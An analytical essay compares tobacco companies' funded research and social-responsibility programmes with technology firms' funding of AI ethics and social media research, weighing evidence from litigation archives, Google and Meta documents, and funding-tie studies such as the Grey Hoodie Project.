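# Tobacco Industry Social Responsibility and Research Funding as a Model for AI Ethics-Washing

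## How tobacco companies used research funding and social responsibility

Critics of the AI industry compare its ethics principles, advisory boards and research grants with the charity, social reports and funded science of the tobacco companies. In both cases, they say, companies under public suspicion spend money to win trust and then use that trust to influence policy. This is usually called ethics-washing, which means displaying a commitment to ethics to gain trust or avoid regulation, without letting that commitment constrain what the company does. Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is a broader, more neutral term for the voluntary programmes, donations and reports by which a company presents itself as serving society as well as its owners, and some of it may be sincere. To show that a programme is ethics-washing, a critic needs evidence of what the company wanted from it and whether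 the company behaved differently afterwards. Researchers have a great deal of this evidence for tobacco, but very little for most other industries.

Tobacco companies used research funding and corporate social responsibility (CSR) for different purposes, though the two are often conflated. From 1954 the companies funded research, mainly to sustain doubt about whether smoking causes disease. From the late 1990s, after lawsuits had exposed that effort, they relied more heavily on CSR, which doesn't require such doubt because a company can concede that its product kills people and still ask to take part in policy discussions as a responsible business. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* (Miller and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) classifies the funded science as "distortion" and the corporate responsibility as "deflection". Anyone who compares an AI company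 to a tobacco company has to specify which practice they mean, because proof of one is not proof of the other.

### The Frank Statement and the Council for Tobacco Research

By late 1953, at least five published epidemiological studies had examined smoking and lung cancer, *Reader's Digest* had reported the findings to a mass readership, and cigarette sales were falling. On 15 December, the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. With help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. PBS's *A Council of War* describes the committee's job as continually insisting that nobody had proved smoking harmful.

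The companies announced the committee on 4 January 1954 in a full-page advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans, according to *TIRC Announced*, a page from the litigation archive based on court papers. The companies wrote that they accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". PBS reproduces their promises to jointly fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge, and appoint an advisory board of scientists with no stake in cigarettes.

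The companies kept some of those promises, at least on paper. The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in 1964, recruited distinguished scientists to its board and gave money to universities. In 1986 CTR said it had given over $130 million to independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a comparison of tobacco and technology companies' funding of academics, accept both figures and agree that the money produced a considerable amount of good research. But internal papers from the manufacturer Brown & Williamson, summarised in Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, show that the industry set up the committee for public relations, to convince people that the hazards of smoking remained unproven.

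The Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) funded research through two channels. Its Scientific Advisory Board rated ordinary grant applications, much as a government funder's reviewers would, while "special projects" did not need the board's approval. From 1966, industry lawyers made many of CTR's funding decisions directly. CTR awarded at least $14.6 million in special projects between 1972 and 1991, and the lawyers helped select the research, design it and circulate the results. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of leaked Brown & Williamson papers by Bero and colleagues, was one of the first to document this. It concluded that scientific merit played little role in the selection of outside projects, despite what the industry had told the public about its review process.

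Lawyers probably did not pick most of the grants through the special projects. The known special projects come to roughly a ninth of the $130 million total, although the two figures cover different years and the smaller one is a minimum. Some accounts describe much broader control. Abdalla and Abdalla write that the people responsible for funding were usually lawyers, who refused any proposal that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. Harmon McAllister, who joined CTR in 1983 and later became its scientific director, testified for the industry on the subject. *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, from the US government's suit against Philip Morris and other companies, describes board members evaluating and rating applications, and the scientific director making decisions based on their advice. McAllister was a paid consultant to CTR by then, and the judge ruled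 against the companies in 2006. McAllister's description of the ordinary grants is still plausible, but it does not help the companies much.

An honest board could award honest grants and still give the companies what they needed, as long as the research was about something other than cigarettes. Most of the Council for Tobacco Research's money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. When Clarence Cook Little, scientific director of the council's predecessor, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, listed its research areas in 1959, heredity came first, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. Law firms acting for the companies paid for studies of genetic factors in lung disease and of the effects of stress and low-protein diets. Each study might be sound, but together they built up a literature in which smoking was one of many possible causes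 of lung cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a much wider count of publications. Those with tobacco industry funding or involvement clustered in chemistry, toxicology, pharmacology and agricultural science, and health topics were far less common.

The industry later used the grants to defend itself in court. At a product liability trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors received a list of all the universities and medical schools that CTR had supported, as evidence that the industry had behaved responsibly. This argument depended on the number of institutions funded and hardly at all on what the grantees had discovered.

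Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, described the uses of the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in a 1978 memo to the company's chairman. "Originally, CTR was organized as a public relations effort," he wrote. He added that the research also discharged a legal responsibility and might allow quick replies to anti-smoking groups, and that the special projects helped to find scientists and doctors who could appear as industry witnesses in lawsuits or before legislators. Having lawyers run the work also meant that legal privilege could keep awkward findings from plaintiffs.

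The companies used the two-channel design again in 1988, when second-hand smoke had become their main threat. Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which between 1989 and 1993 awarded $11.2 million to projects reviewed by scientists and $4.0 million to projects reviewed by a board of tobacco executives. Seventy per cent of the scientist-reviewed projects dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of the executive-reviewed projects dealt with second-hand smoke. Data from three of the executive-reviewed projects reached federal hearings on smoking and indoor air. Bero infers from the pattern of awards that the larger channel gave the companies credibility while the smaller one produced material for use against regulation. This inference closely fits Pepples's memo.

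### Project Whitecoat

In the late 1980s, Philip Morris and the law firm Covington & Burling ran Project Whitecoat, a covert plan to recruit European scientists for the debate over second-hand smoke. The plan was meant to avoid the obvious industry link of a research council with "tobacco" in its name. Its stated goals were to "resist and roll back smoking restrictions" and to restore the social acceptability of smoking.

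Philip Morris explained to its British competitors in London on 17 February 1988 how it recruited scientists as consultants. Sharon Boyse, a scientist at British American Tobacco, took notes, which Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science* quotes at length. According to the notes, the purpose was "to keep the controversy alive". Ideally the recruits would have "no previous connections with tobacco companies" and no record of public statements on smoking and health. Philip Morris asked a couple of scientists in each country to list possible consultants. Those scientists, or the lawyers, then asked the people on the list whether they were interested in indoor air quality, without mentioning tobacco at this stage. The recruiters collected CVs and weeded out "anti-smokers" and people with "unsuitable backgrounds". Philip Morris's own scientists would set the general direction of any research, and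 lawyers would filter out sensitive areas.

Boyse had doubts about this, including whether open vetting by lawyers would frighten off the scientists the companies wanted. By 1990, though, Covington & Burling was claiming successes. It said that one consultant advised a House of Commons committee, another had become an editor at *The Lancet*, and a third had researched keeping pet birds as a cause of lung cancer. These claims are good evidence of what Philip Morris was paying for, but much weaker evidence that any consultant changed a decision, because the firm was boasting about its own work.

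### How the documents became public

Almost everything above about motive comes from internal company documents that were never meant for outsiders. Whistleblowers leaked a first batch, mostly from Brown & Williamson, in the mid-1990s. In 1998 the State of Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield settled a suit against the major companies, and later that year the attorneys general of 46 states reached the Master Settlement Agreement with them. These settlements made millions of the companies' documents public. The University of California, San Francisco, now keeps more than 14 million of them in a searchable online library.

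Working with the archive is slow. For their study of smoking policy in apartment buildings, Miller and Vijayaraghavan began with about 3,000 search results, examined 300, and found 30 that were relevant. They could not establish how closely Philip Morris was involved in one youth programme because the contract was marked "Restricted" under attorney-client privilege. A memo may also record what one executive or consultant hoped for rather than what the company later did.

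No comparable archive exists for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that these companies intend to influence academia, because they cannot prove it, and they note that tobacco companies' intentions are visible only because of litigation.

According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, the settlement also dissolved CTR, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the industry's trade association, the Tobacco Institute, and the 2006 ruling barred US companies from re-creating them in form or function. The ban was needed because Philip Morris had started a new external research programme in 2000 with a structure much like that of the Center for Indoor Air Research, and three of the programme's six advisory board members had earlier ties to the center.

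### Social responsibility as a way back in

Until the 1990s, governments generally treated tobacco companies as legitimate stakeholders. The documents severely damaged that standing, as *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* observes, and by then funding more science would have done little to repair it. The companies wanted officials to accept them again as partners in making policy, and CSR gave them a way to pursue this. British American Tobacco, for example, used it when seeking a hearing from the UK health department.

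From 1989 the Tobacco Institute built relationships with public housing authorities in the United States by paying for fire-safety programmes and smoke detectors in low-income homes. In a memo on one such scheme, in Memphis, a consultant hoped for political gains with Black firefighters' associations and the mayors of large cities. In 1993 and 1994 Philip Morris put more than $71 million into low-income housing. The companies could do all this without disputing the link between smoking and cancer. The Institute even ran a youth programme, "Tobacco: Helping Youth Say No", on the premise that children should not smoke.

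Voluntary codes worked in a similar way. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 strategic planning document, written for a major UK-based tobacco company, which shows that the companies knew their voluntary agreements on marketing and pack labelling were ineffective. They promoted the agreements anyway to head off binding rules and to gain credibility with governments and access to them, then quietly got around the terms. The same article reports that the industry's youth smoking prevention programmes either made no difference or increased smoking among young people. The voluntary agreements are a clear case of ethics-washing, since there is evidence both of the companies' purpose and that the agreements did not constrain them.

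In public housing, CSR does not appear to have achieved what the companies hoped for. Some 500 housing agencies in 27 states voluntarily adopted smoke-free policies between 1992 and 2005, while the industry was courting them. More might have done so without the smoke detectors and after-school clubs, but this is unknown because Miller and Vijayaraghavan had no comparison group of agencies that the industry had not approached.

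### Article 5.3

The strongest official response to all this is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which WHO member states adopted in 2003. The outcry over the documents contributed to the treaty. Article 5.3 requires governments that have joined to protect their tobacco-control policies from the commercial and other vested interests of the industry. Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and do so in the open. They should turn down partnerships and any voluntary codes offered in place of enforceable law. They should also not endorse or take part in anything the companies describe as socially responsible.

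The article is based on the premise that the industry's interests and those of public health are in irreconcilable conflict, so officials should keep their distance from a tobacco company even if its social programmes are sincere. Institutions have been slow to extend this drastic premise to other industries. *Academic collaborations and public health* (Urai, 2026) points out that many universities still defend working with fossil fuel companies if the work has some link to the energy transition.

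The article also did not end corporate influence where it does apply. *Standardised tobacco packaging* (Hatchard, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) examined the British debate of 2011 to 2013 over plain cigarette packs to see how companies were adapting to their reduced access to policymakers. It counted 109 organisations involved in opposing the measure, excluding tobacco manufacturers and packaging firms. Of these, 82 had a financial relationship with at least one multinational tobacco company. Some of the 82 may well have opposed plain packs on principle, and the financial ties alone don't show whether they did. But a minister who had stopped meeting the tobacco companies could still have spent much time hearing from organisations with financial ties to them.

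## What internal company documents show

British American Tobacco (BAT) spent much of 2000 trying to get the UK Department of Health to talk to it again. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Access to Policy Élites* (Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues, 2011) examines how CSR helped, using the company's own papers. The team searched the litigation archive and found 9,603 documents on CSR and social reporting, many of them duplicates. They studied 764 closely, all dated between 1998 and 2000.

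They were looking for two effects, access and issue definition. Access means that officials consider a company's views, and the usual sign is a meeting. Issue definition means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, for instance whether a meeting about smoking deals with an advertising ban or "safer" cigarettes. A company can have access without issue definition if officials listen to it and then return to their own agenda. It can also have both and still fail to get the policy it wants.

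### British American Tobacco and the Department of Health

BAT had long been a political insider in Britain. Conservative governments preferred voluntary agreements on tobacco, and the trade department acted as the company's sponsor in government. Labour, which won the 1997 election, planned to ban tobacco advertising, and the release of internal industry papers deepened distrust of the companies. By 2000 Martin Broughton, BAT's chairman, was calling relations with the health department a "Mexican stand-off".

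A motive for CSR is stated unusually plainly in two documents from 1998. In an October letter to BAT's national businesses, Broughton said the company had to become trusted again to gain "the access and influence that we need externally", and that a reputation as a good corporate citizen would help. In a draft budget, a consultant advised supporting projects of high political priority that would build "platforms for dialogue" with rule-makers.

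The main vehicle in Britain was a programme called Partnership for Change, which BAT first devised to answer criticism from a House of Commons inquiry. Some of its 20 proposals were concrete, such as raising the legal age for buying tobacco from 16 to 18. Officials could pursue several others only by meeting with tobacco companies: a forum on responsible marketing, a summit on underage smoking, and a scientific forum on lower-risk products.

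In January 2000 Broughton wrote to Alan Milburn, the health secretary, proposing a meeting on five areas where the company and the government might work together. Milburn refused. Three months later Broughton wrote to the prime minister, Tony Blair, following up a conversation at the Multinational Chairman's Group, an informal group of the heads of Britain's largest multinationals. He spent nearly all of the long letter arguing for lower taxes, and suggested in two lines at the end that the government might cooperate on Partnership for Change. Blair rejected all the tax arguments but replied that health officials would be "very happy" to meet Broughton about the programme.

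This exchange is the best evidence in the study because it comes close to a controlled comparison. One man made two requests to the same reader in the same letter, and only the one about social responsibility made any progress. But a meeting is also much easier to grant than a tax cut, so the social responsibility label may not fully explain the difference.

Broughton had a similar meeting with Stephen Byers, the trade secretary. BAT hoped to talk the government out of the advertising ban, but Byers closed the subject by calling the ban a manifesto commitment. The BAT delegation then raised its forum on responsible marketing, which Byers and his team were prepared to discuss even though it might conflict with a ban. Byers also offered to speak to Milburn if BAT could produce a four- or five-point agenda of common ground. BAT's answer largely repeated Partnership for Change.

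Broughton next went to an annual seminar for senior civil servants and business leaders, mainly to meet Chris Kelly, the most senior civil servant at the health department. Afterwards he sent Kelly the proposals, with a copy of Blair's reply to show that the prime minister approved. Kelly referred the company to Mohammed Haroon, a branch head who dealt with cancer prevention and substance misuse. Adrian Payne, BAT's international scientific affairs manager, went to the meeting with Haroon and wrote it up for colleagues. Its theme, "prearranged at my suggestion", was risk communication and "safer" cigarettes.

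Fooks and colleagues call this choice of theme "issue definition". The department already met the manufacturers' trade association about narrow matters such as additives, and Payne wanted a conversation "at a more strategic level". Safer cigarettes gave industry scientists and health officials something in common, which BAT saw as a first step towards restoring the reputation of industry-funded science. The theme also kept the discussion away from advertising and tax, on which ministers had already turned the company down.

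Haroon asked how realistic it was to expect dialogue while the industry was suing the government, and said that trust would take time. Payne left with a list of further invitations to make: a tour of BAT's laboratories, an observer's place at a training session, and a request for comments on the company's website. He also considered giving officials a series of presentations so that they would not be "dependent on third parties' views". He hoped that Broughton and Milburn would eventually meet.

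CSR also gave BAT more parts of government to approach. Before the seminar, one of its managers listed four government departments with CSR units or interests, plus a unit in the Cabinet Office. Officials there usually knew much less about tobacco companies than the health department did. But having more contacts did not guarantee a discussion. When Michael Meacher, the environment minister, wrote to ask about emissions, waste and environmental targets, Broughton's long reply opened with Partnership for Change and invited Meacher to discuss it, but Meacher ignored the invitation.

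BAT had asked to meet the health secretary but was given a meeting with a branch head, and it did not get a change of policy. British tobacco policy after 1997 mostly went against the industry, and some health officials told the company directly that their willingness to listen did not make policy negotiable. The company documents give only BAT's side. Fooks and colleagues tried to interview the officials involved but did not succeed, so there is no independent account of why anyone agreed to a meeting or how Haroon thought his had gone.

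The influence of CSR is also hard to separate from that of Broughton's connections. In the same period, BAT faced a possible investigation into its alleged complicity in cigarette smuggling. According to a 2004 reconstruction by *The Guardian*, retold by Fooks and colleagues, Byers twice refused to see Broughton, who then put his case to Blair at a private breakfast. Byers granted the meeting after that, and the trade department chose a type of inquiry with weaker powers and no published report. The inquiry ended almost four years later without action, for lack of evidence. If this account is right, BAT won its most valuable concession through its chairman's access to Blair, and social responsibility had little to do with it.

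Fooks and colleagues expect CSR to achieve more where governments are friendlier or officials know less about the product. They point to the food and alcohol companies in Britain's Public Health Responsibility Deal, a voluntary scheme. Business members outnumbered others two to one in the groups that set health objectives for those industries. Their hypothesis is sensible, but a case study of one hostile department can't test it.

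### Donations and public opinion

Charity served similar purposes. *Corporate Philanthropy, Political Influence, and Health Policy* (Fooks and Gilmore, 2013) draws on 459 BAT documents and earlier research on the industry to identify six political uses of donations. Companies gave money to build alliances, weaken opponents, gain access, create direct leverage over policymakers, make themselves more credible as sources of information, and shift the agenda. The evidence for these uses is uneven. For example, Fooks and Gilmore found no specific BAT donation made to boost credibility, and inferred that use from what the company wrote about reputation in general.

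The evidence on shifting the agenda is much better. BAT's Chinese business supported the Beijing Liver Foundation, founded in 1997, partly to "divert the public attention from smoking and health issues to liver diseases". The tobacco research council's grants on heredity took the same approach. Hepatitis was a real health problem, and the money may well have helped people who had it. In Bangladesh in 1994, the head of BAT's local company used charitable donations as leverage, warning the chair of the revenue board that a tax rise could leave no cash for them. Neither document records whether the officials gave way.

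Company papers are an even worse guide to whether corporate social responsibility (CSR) wins over the public. An experiment can test this better. *Association between tobacco company corporate social responsibility claims, support for the company* (Borges, Turci and colleagues, 2026) reports one conducted online with 4,047 Brazilian adults in early 2023. The researchers invented a tobacco company, Cruzeiro do Sul, and made two three-minute videos describing its business. One video also described the company's support for family farms and local communities, its environmental practices and its work on racial inclusion. Participants were assigned to the videos at random, so any systematic difference in their answers should come from the added claims.

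People who saw the CSR video rated the company 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale. The effect was nearly twice as large among women (0.21) as among men (0.11). The video had no detectable effect on support for tobacco control policies, such as plain packs and a ban on sponsorship. The estimated change was −0.004 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.04. The interval rules out anything but a tiny effect from this video. Viewers also did not become significantly more willing to try the company's products.

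Borges and colleagues also report that the CSR group was 14% more likely to see the company's cigarettes as less harmful than other brands. This finding is weaker than it sounds because they grouped "similarly harmful" answers with "less harmful" ones, and "similarly harmful" is a reasonable answer when comparing cigarette brands. Some of the shift could come from people no longer assuming that an unfamiliar brand must be worse than the rest.

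They reasonably caution that real campaigns last for years and that one short video may not change settled views on policy. The experiment also supports only the first half of Broughton's 1998 reasoning, that good works improve a company's reputation. In his plan, the better reputation would then influence officials, but the experiment did not include any officials.

### Google's review of sensitive topics

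The best-known internal messages about AI research at a technology company became public in December 2020, when Reuters reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review to its checks on its scientists' papers. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In one case, a senior manager reviewing a paper on recommendation systems told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges.

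When a company asks scientists to change the tone of a paper, a careful reader can sometimes still see what they found. Consultation before the work begins could matter more, because if lawyers talk a scientist out of a study, there is no paper to read. The Reuters report shows that Google had such a process and that managers intervened in particular papers, but it doesn't show how many studies Google's scientists never started.

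### The Meta papers

Papers from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, concern this earlier stage of research. They emerged from lawsuits over harm to young users, after long arguments about legal privilege. In July 2026 the highest court in Washington, D.C. left in place orders requiring Meta to disclose communications about its research on young users' well-being, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. In September a federal judge in California ordered the company to reconsider its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. Tobacco companies had also routed sensitive research through lawyers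 to keep it from plaintiffs.

Newly unredacted papers became public on 23 October 2026. Cailin O'Connor, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, summarised them in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026). O'Connor is a committed critic who has also co-written research on undisclosed industry ties in social media studies. According to O'Connor, Meta's researchers were frustrated that company lawyers were stopping them from studying young people's mental health on its platforms. One response was to ask, "if the study only included questions about social support/positive outcomes would legal approve?" Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* also reports that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study effects on teenagers' health.

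The researchers' question illustrates design bias, which means choosing a study's questions, measures or duration so that an unwelcome finding becomes less likely. If Meta had approved the narrower study, its staff could have sampled teenagers properly, analysed the answers honestly and reported, perhaps correctly, that many of them find support online. But a survey with no questions about lost sleep or self-harm cannot detect either, and a reviewer who checked every calculation would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a study lasting a few weeks will miss a harm that takes two years to appear.

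Design bias also doesn't require dishonest researchers. Academics have told O'Connor that their friends at Meta are good people and good scientists, and nothing in the papers gives reason to doubt it. In this case, the scientists wanted to do the study, but the lawyers stood in the way.

Meta staff also planned to work with the US National Academies of Sciences on an assessment of social media and young people's mental health. They hoped to "get credit" for proposing it and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions". If they could not influence the Academies enough, they would consider another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded". The last phrase is the most damaging because a company can change its product features, and a regulator can order it to, so a study that leaves them out is of limited use to anyone deciding what Meta should do differently.

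It is unclear whether the plan worked. An expert committee of the Academies published a report on social media and adolescent health that found small effects and weak associations. This result is convenient for Meta, but it may also be correct, and wanting to shape a committee's questions is poor evidence that the committee allowed it. Settling the question would require the Academies' own records of how they drew up the committee's task.

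### The plan against Jonathan Haidt

The part of the papers that drew most attention concerns Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health and supports keeping under-16s off it. Law360 describes an internal goal to get academics to "disavow" and "turn against" him. Qué!'s *Meta planeó una 'estrategia de susurro' contra Jonathan Haidt* (2026) dates the discussions to 2023 and refers to a "whisper strategy". In notes of one meeting, Curtiss Cobb, then a vice president of research at Meta, appears to ask how to turn academics against Haidt: "Can't co-opt them, so how do we enrage them?" Auerbach (2026), in *Meta's Jonathan Haidt 'smear campaign' is Big Tech overreach*, quotes the line and points out that the speakers were on a research team and were not Meta's top executives.

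The notes record brainstorming and do not show that anyone carried out the ideas. The remark apparently made by Cobb is even based on the assumption that academics could not be bought. Records from Project Whitecoat, by contrast, show recruiters approaching and vetting scientists.

The academics drawn into the story deny taking part. One person at Meta hoped to "get Gellman to write a take-down piece", presumably meaning the statistician Andrew Gelman. *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) reports Gelman's statement that nobody at the company ever contacted him about Haidt. Gelman has called the revelation "absolutely horrible". Candice Odgers, a psychologist who criticized Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in a *Nature* review, came under suspicion after an article in *The Times* linked the dispute over the book to the notes. In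 *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (2026), Odgers writes that Meta does not fund her research and has never approached her to influence her public statements. Heer found no direct reference to her in the notes.

These denials are credible, and nothing in the notes contradicts them. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, boyd (2026) adds that many scholars who disagree with Haidt knew nothing about Meta's plan. They now have to defend their sincerity. A critic who assumes Meta paid for every finding that suits it will be wrong about some of them, and the papers don't identify which, if any, the company influenced.

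Meta also develops AI, but these disclosures concern teenagers' use of its social media platforms and provide very little evidence about why any company publishes AI principles or funds AI ethics research. No comparable set of documents appears to have come out so far showing how an AI developer handles research into the harms of its models. The Google messages are the closest, and they cover a handful of papers at one company in 2020.

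## What counts of funding ties show

Without such files from AI companies, critics of their research funding have had to work from CVs, acknowledgements and lists of grant winners. These sources show who took money from whom, but not what the company wanted for it. Finding out what the company got also requires comparing the work of researchers with and without ties.

### The Grey Hoodie study

"The Grey Hoodie Project", the best-known count, is named after the tobacco industry's Project Whitecoat. Abdalla and Abdalla drew on the tobacco literature to identify four aims that a company's money can serve in a university: to make the company look socially responsible, to influence the university's events and decisions, to influence what individual scientists study, and to find sympathetic academics the company can use. They then looked for signs of each aim at 14 large technology companies,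 including Google, Facebook and OpenAI.

The paper has more evidence about events than about sympathetic academics. On academics it relies mostly on anecdotes, such as a former Google policy employee's account of using a professor to influence policy. For events, it reports that Google had sponsored FAccT, an academic conference on the social effects of computing, in each of the three years it had been held. At NeurIPS, the top machine-learning conference, all but one of the ethics-related workshops between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation. The exception was a workshop on AI in finance, which featured four heads of AI from big banks.

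The numbers people quote are about individual scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla went through the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They recorded whether each professor had ever won a grant or award from one of the 14 companies, been funded by one as a doctoral student or postdoc, or worked for one, even as an intern or consultant. Professors counted as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on it between January 2015 and April 2020.

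Of the 49 professors who met that test, 33 had published enough about their funding to be classified. Big Tech had directly funded 19 of the 33 (58%). When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted training and jobs, 32 of the 33 (97%) had had a financial tie to Big Tech at some point in their careers.

If none of the 16 unclassified professors had taken Big Tech money, the direct-funding share would be 39%, and if all of them had, it would be 71%. The 58% may well be too high, because a single grant listed on a sparse website was enough to count a professor as funded, while counting one as unfunded required a fairly full CV. It could also be too low, since the study treated published CVs as complete and some professors may leave grants off theirs. Either way, Abdalla and Abdalla go too far when they write that a majority of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", since a professor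 who won an award in 2012 may not be seeking money now.

The more important comparison is with other computer scientists. Big Tech had directly funded 48 of the 83 AI professors whose funding was known (58%, the same share as for ethics faculty) and 29 of the 66 outside AI (44%). So the companies seem to have favoured AI, but there is no sign that they singled out ethics. 75 of 85 AI professors (88%) had a tie of any kind, compared with 97% of ethics faculty, a difference of about three people. (The school-by-school figures behind the 88% don't add up, apparently because two rows repeat those for ethics faculty, but the total fits the rest of the study.) Tobacco lawyers, by contrast, picked special projects for their usefulness in court. Ethics researchers could still become dependent on the companies' money even if nobody aimed it at them.

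The 97% figure is a very inclusive measure of exposure, in which a summer internship during a doctorate counts the same as a large current grant. Mohamed Abdalla, who interned at Google and still wrote a paper attacking the industry's influence, would count too. The study did not examine whether professors with ties reached different conclusions from those without them.

Abdalla and Abdalla also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary published after 2015 on machine learning and fairness, bias or similar terms. They found 17 position papers on AI's effects on society, 10 of which (59%) had at least one author with a past or present tie. With so few papers, reclassifying one would change the share by about six points.

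Later papers have overstated these results. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) describes the 59% as covering papers in top AI journals, but it covers papers in *Nature* and *Science*, which are not AI journals. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reproduces a chart from the study under the claim that a large majority of academic computer scientists have had Big Tech money or jobs. The study covered 267 professors at four elite universities. It found ties for 125 of them and was inconclusive for another 119.

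### Peer review, disclosure and independence

Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising beyond elite universities, where money and computing power are concentrated. They also call the tobacco analogy "polarizing and imperfect". Most people think that technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much easier to trace a death to smoking than to show that a recommendation algorithm has damaged democracy. They kept the analogy because early readers could not see how funding might sway research, and took the idea more seriously after thinking about tobacco. They are candid about this, but readers' distaste for cigarette companies is not evidence that Google's funding sways research.

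Many of those early readers believed that peer review would protect the field. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that medicine and public health also have peer review, and did not regard it as a solution to the influence of tobacco money. A reviewer can find mistakes in a manuscript but cannot correct for the studies that nobody proposed because nobody would fund them.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" argues that disclosure is not enough, because it only tells readers that a problem exists. The paper favors what the ethicist Daniel Goldberg calls "sequestration", which means ending or sharply reducing the financial relationship. It would require financial independence of anyone who claims to study technology's effects on society. It suggests that ethics research could move out of computer science departments, which could still take company money for technical work. In the meantime, it proposes that every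 researcher post a full funding history online and that universities publish their position on company grants. Another suggestion is that companies could pay national funding bodies instead of individual scientists.

The argument for independence is good if company money biases research, since a reader who sees a disclosure still has to guess how large the bias is. But the study did not measure bias in AI ethics. Its evidence of bias comes from other fields, especially tobacco research.

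### Whether funding changes findings

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, compared 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The BMJ's news report, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, said that affiliated authors were "88 times more likely" to reach this conclusion, but 88 is an odds ratio, which is far larger than the ratio of probabilities when an outcome is this common. The affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to find no harm.

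A sevenfold difference is still very large. Barnes and Bero controlled for the articles' quality, topic, year and peer-review status, and found that only the authors' affiliation predicted the conclusion. This suggests that readers could not rely on peer review to filter out the bias. They could not rely on disclosure either, because three quarters of the articles did not reveal their funding.

Even this result doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the companies may have sought out people who already doubted the harm. In 2017, Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described how a company can distort a whole field's findings, without changing anyone's conduct, by funding researchers whose methods already give favourable results. They named this industrial selection. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example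 of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to make the drugs look safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent because of the funding.

For example, suppose that 100 researchers each write one paper on whether a product is harmful. Fifty use methods that find harm 80% of the time, and the other 50 use methods that find it 20% of the time. The first group writes 40 papers that find harm and the second writes 10, for a total of 50%. A company then funds the second group enough to triple its output to 150 papers, 30 of which find harm. Now 70 of 200 papers find harm, or 35%, even though all 100 researchers are as honest as before and use the same methods.

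The effect can also continue after the funding ends. If universities hire from each camp in proportion to its publications, the next 100 researchers will include 25 from the first camp and 75 from the second. If each then writes one paper without funding, 35% of those papers will again find harm.

Something like this may have happened in research on social media. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers checked 295 papers in that field from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for disclosable ties. These were funding, collaboration or employment recent enough that the journal's rules call for authors to declare them. The cut-off was three to five years, depending on the journal, so old internships did not count. They included ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft.

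They found disclosable ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% showed any link to industry in the published article. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. The true figures are probably higher, because when the team checked journal editors' CVs, only 14% of the years of company funding listed there also appeared in public sources.

The ties were concentrated in a small group. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if companies simply wanted to work with the most prominent people.

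Papers with ties were also unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and unusually scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. A company might well prefer scientists to study its users' mistakes instead of its own design choices. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether ties changed what scientists studied or companies chose scientists who already had suitable interests. People who study platform design may also avoid the companies, or ask for data and not get it. And research on mental health, where the companies have a great deal to lose, had about the same share of tied papers as the whole field.

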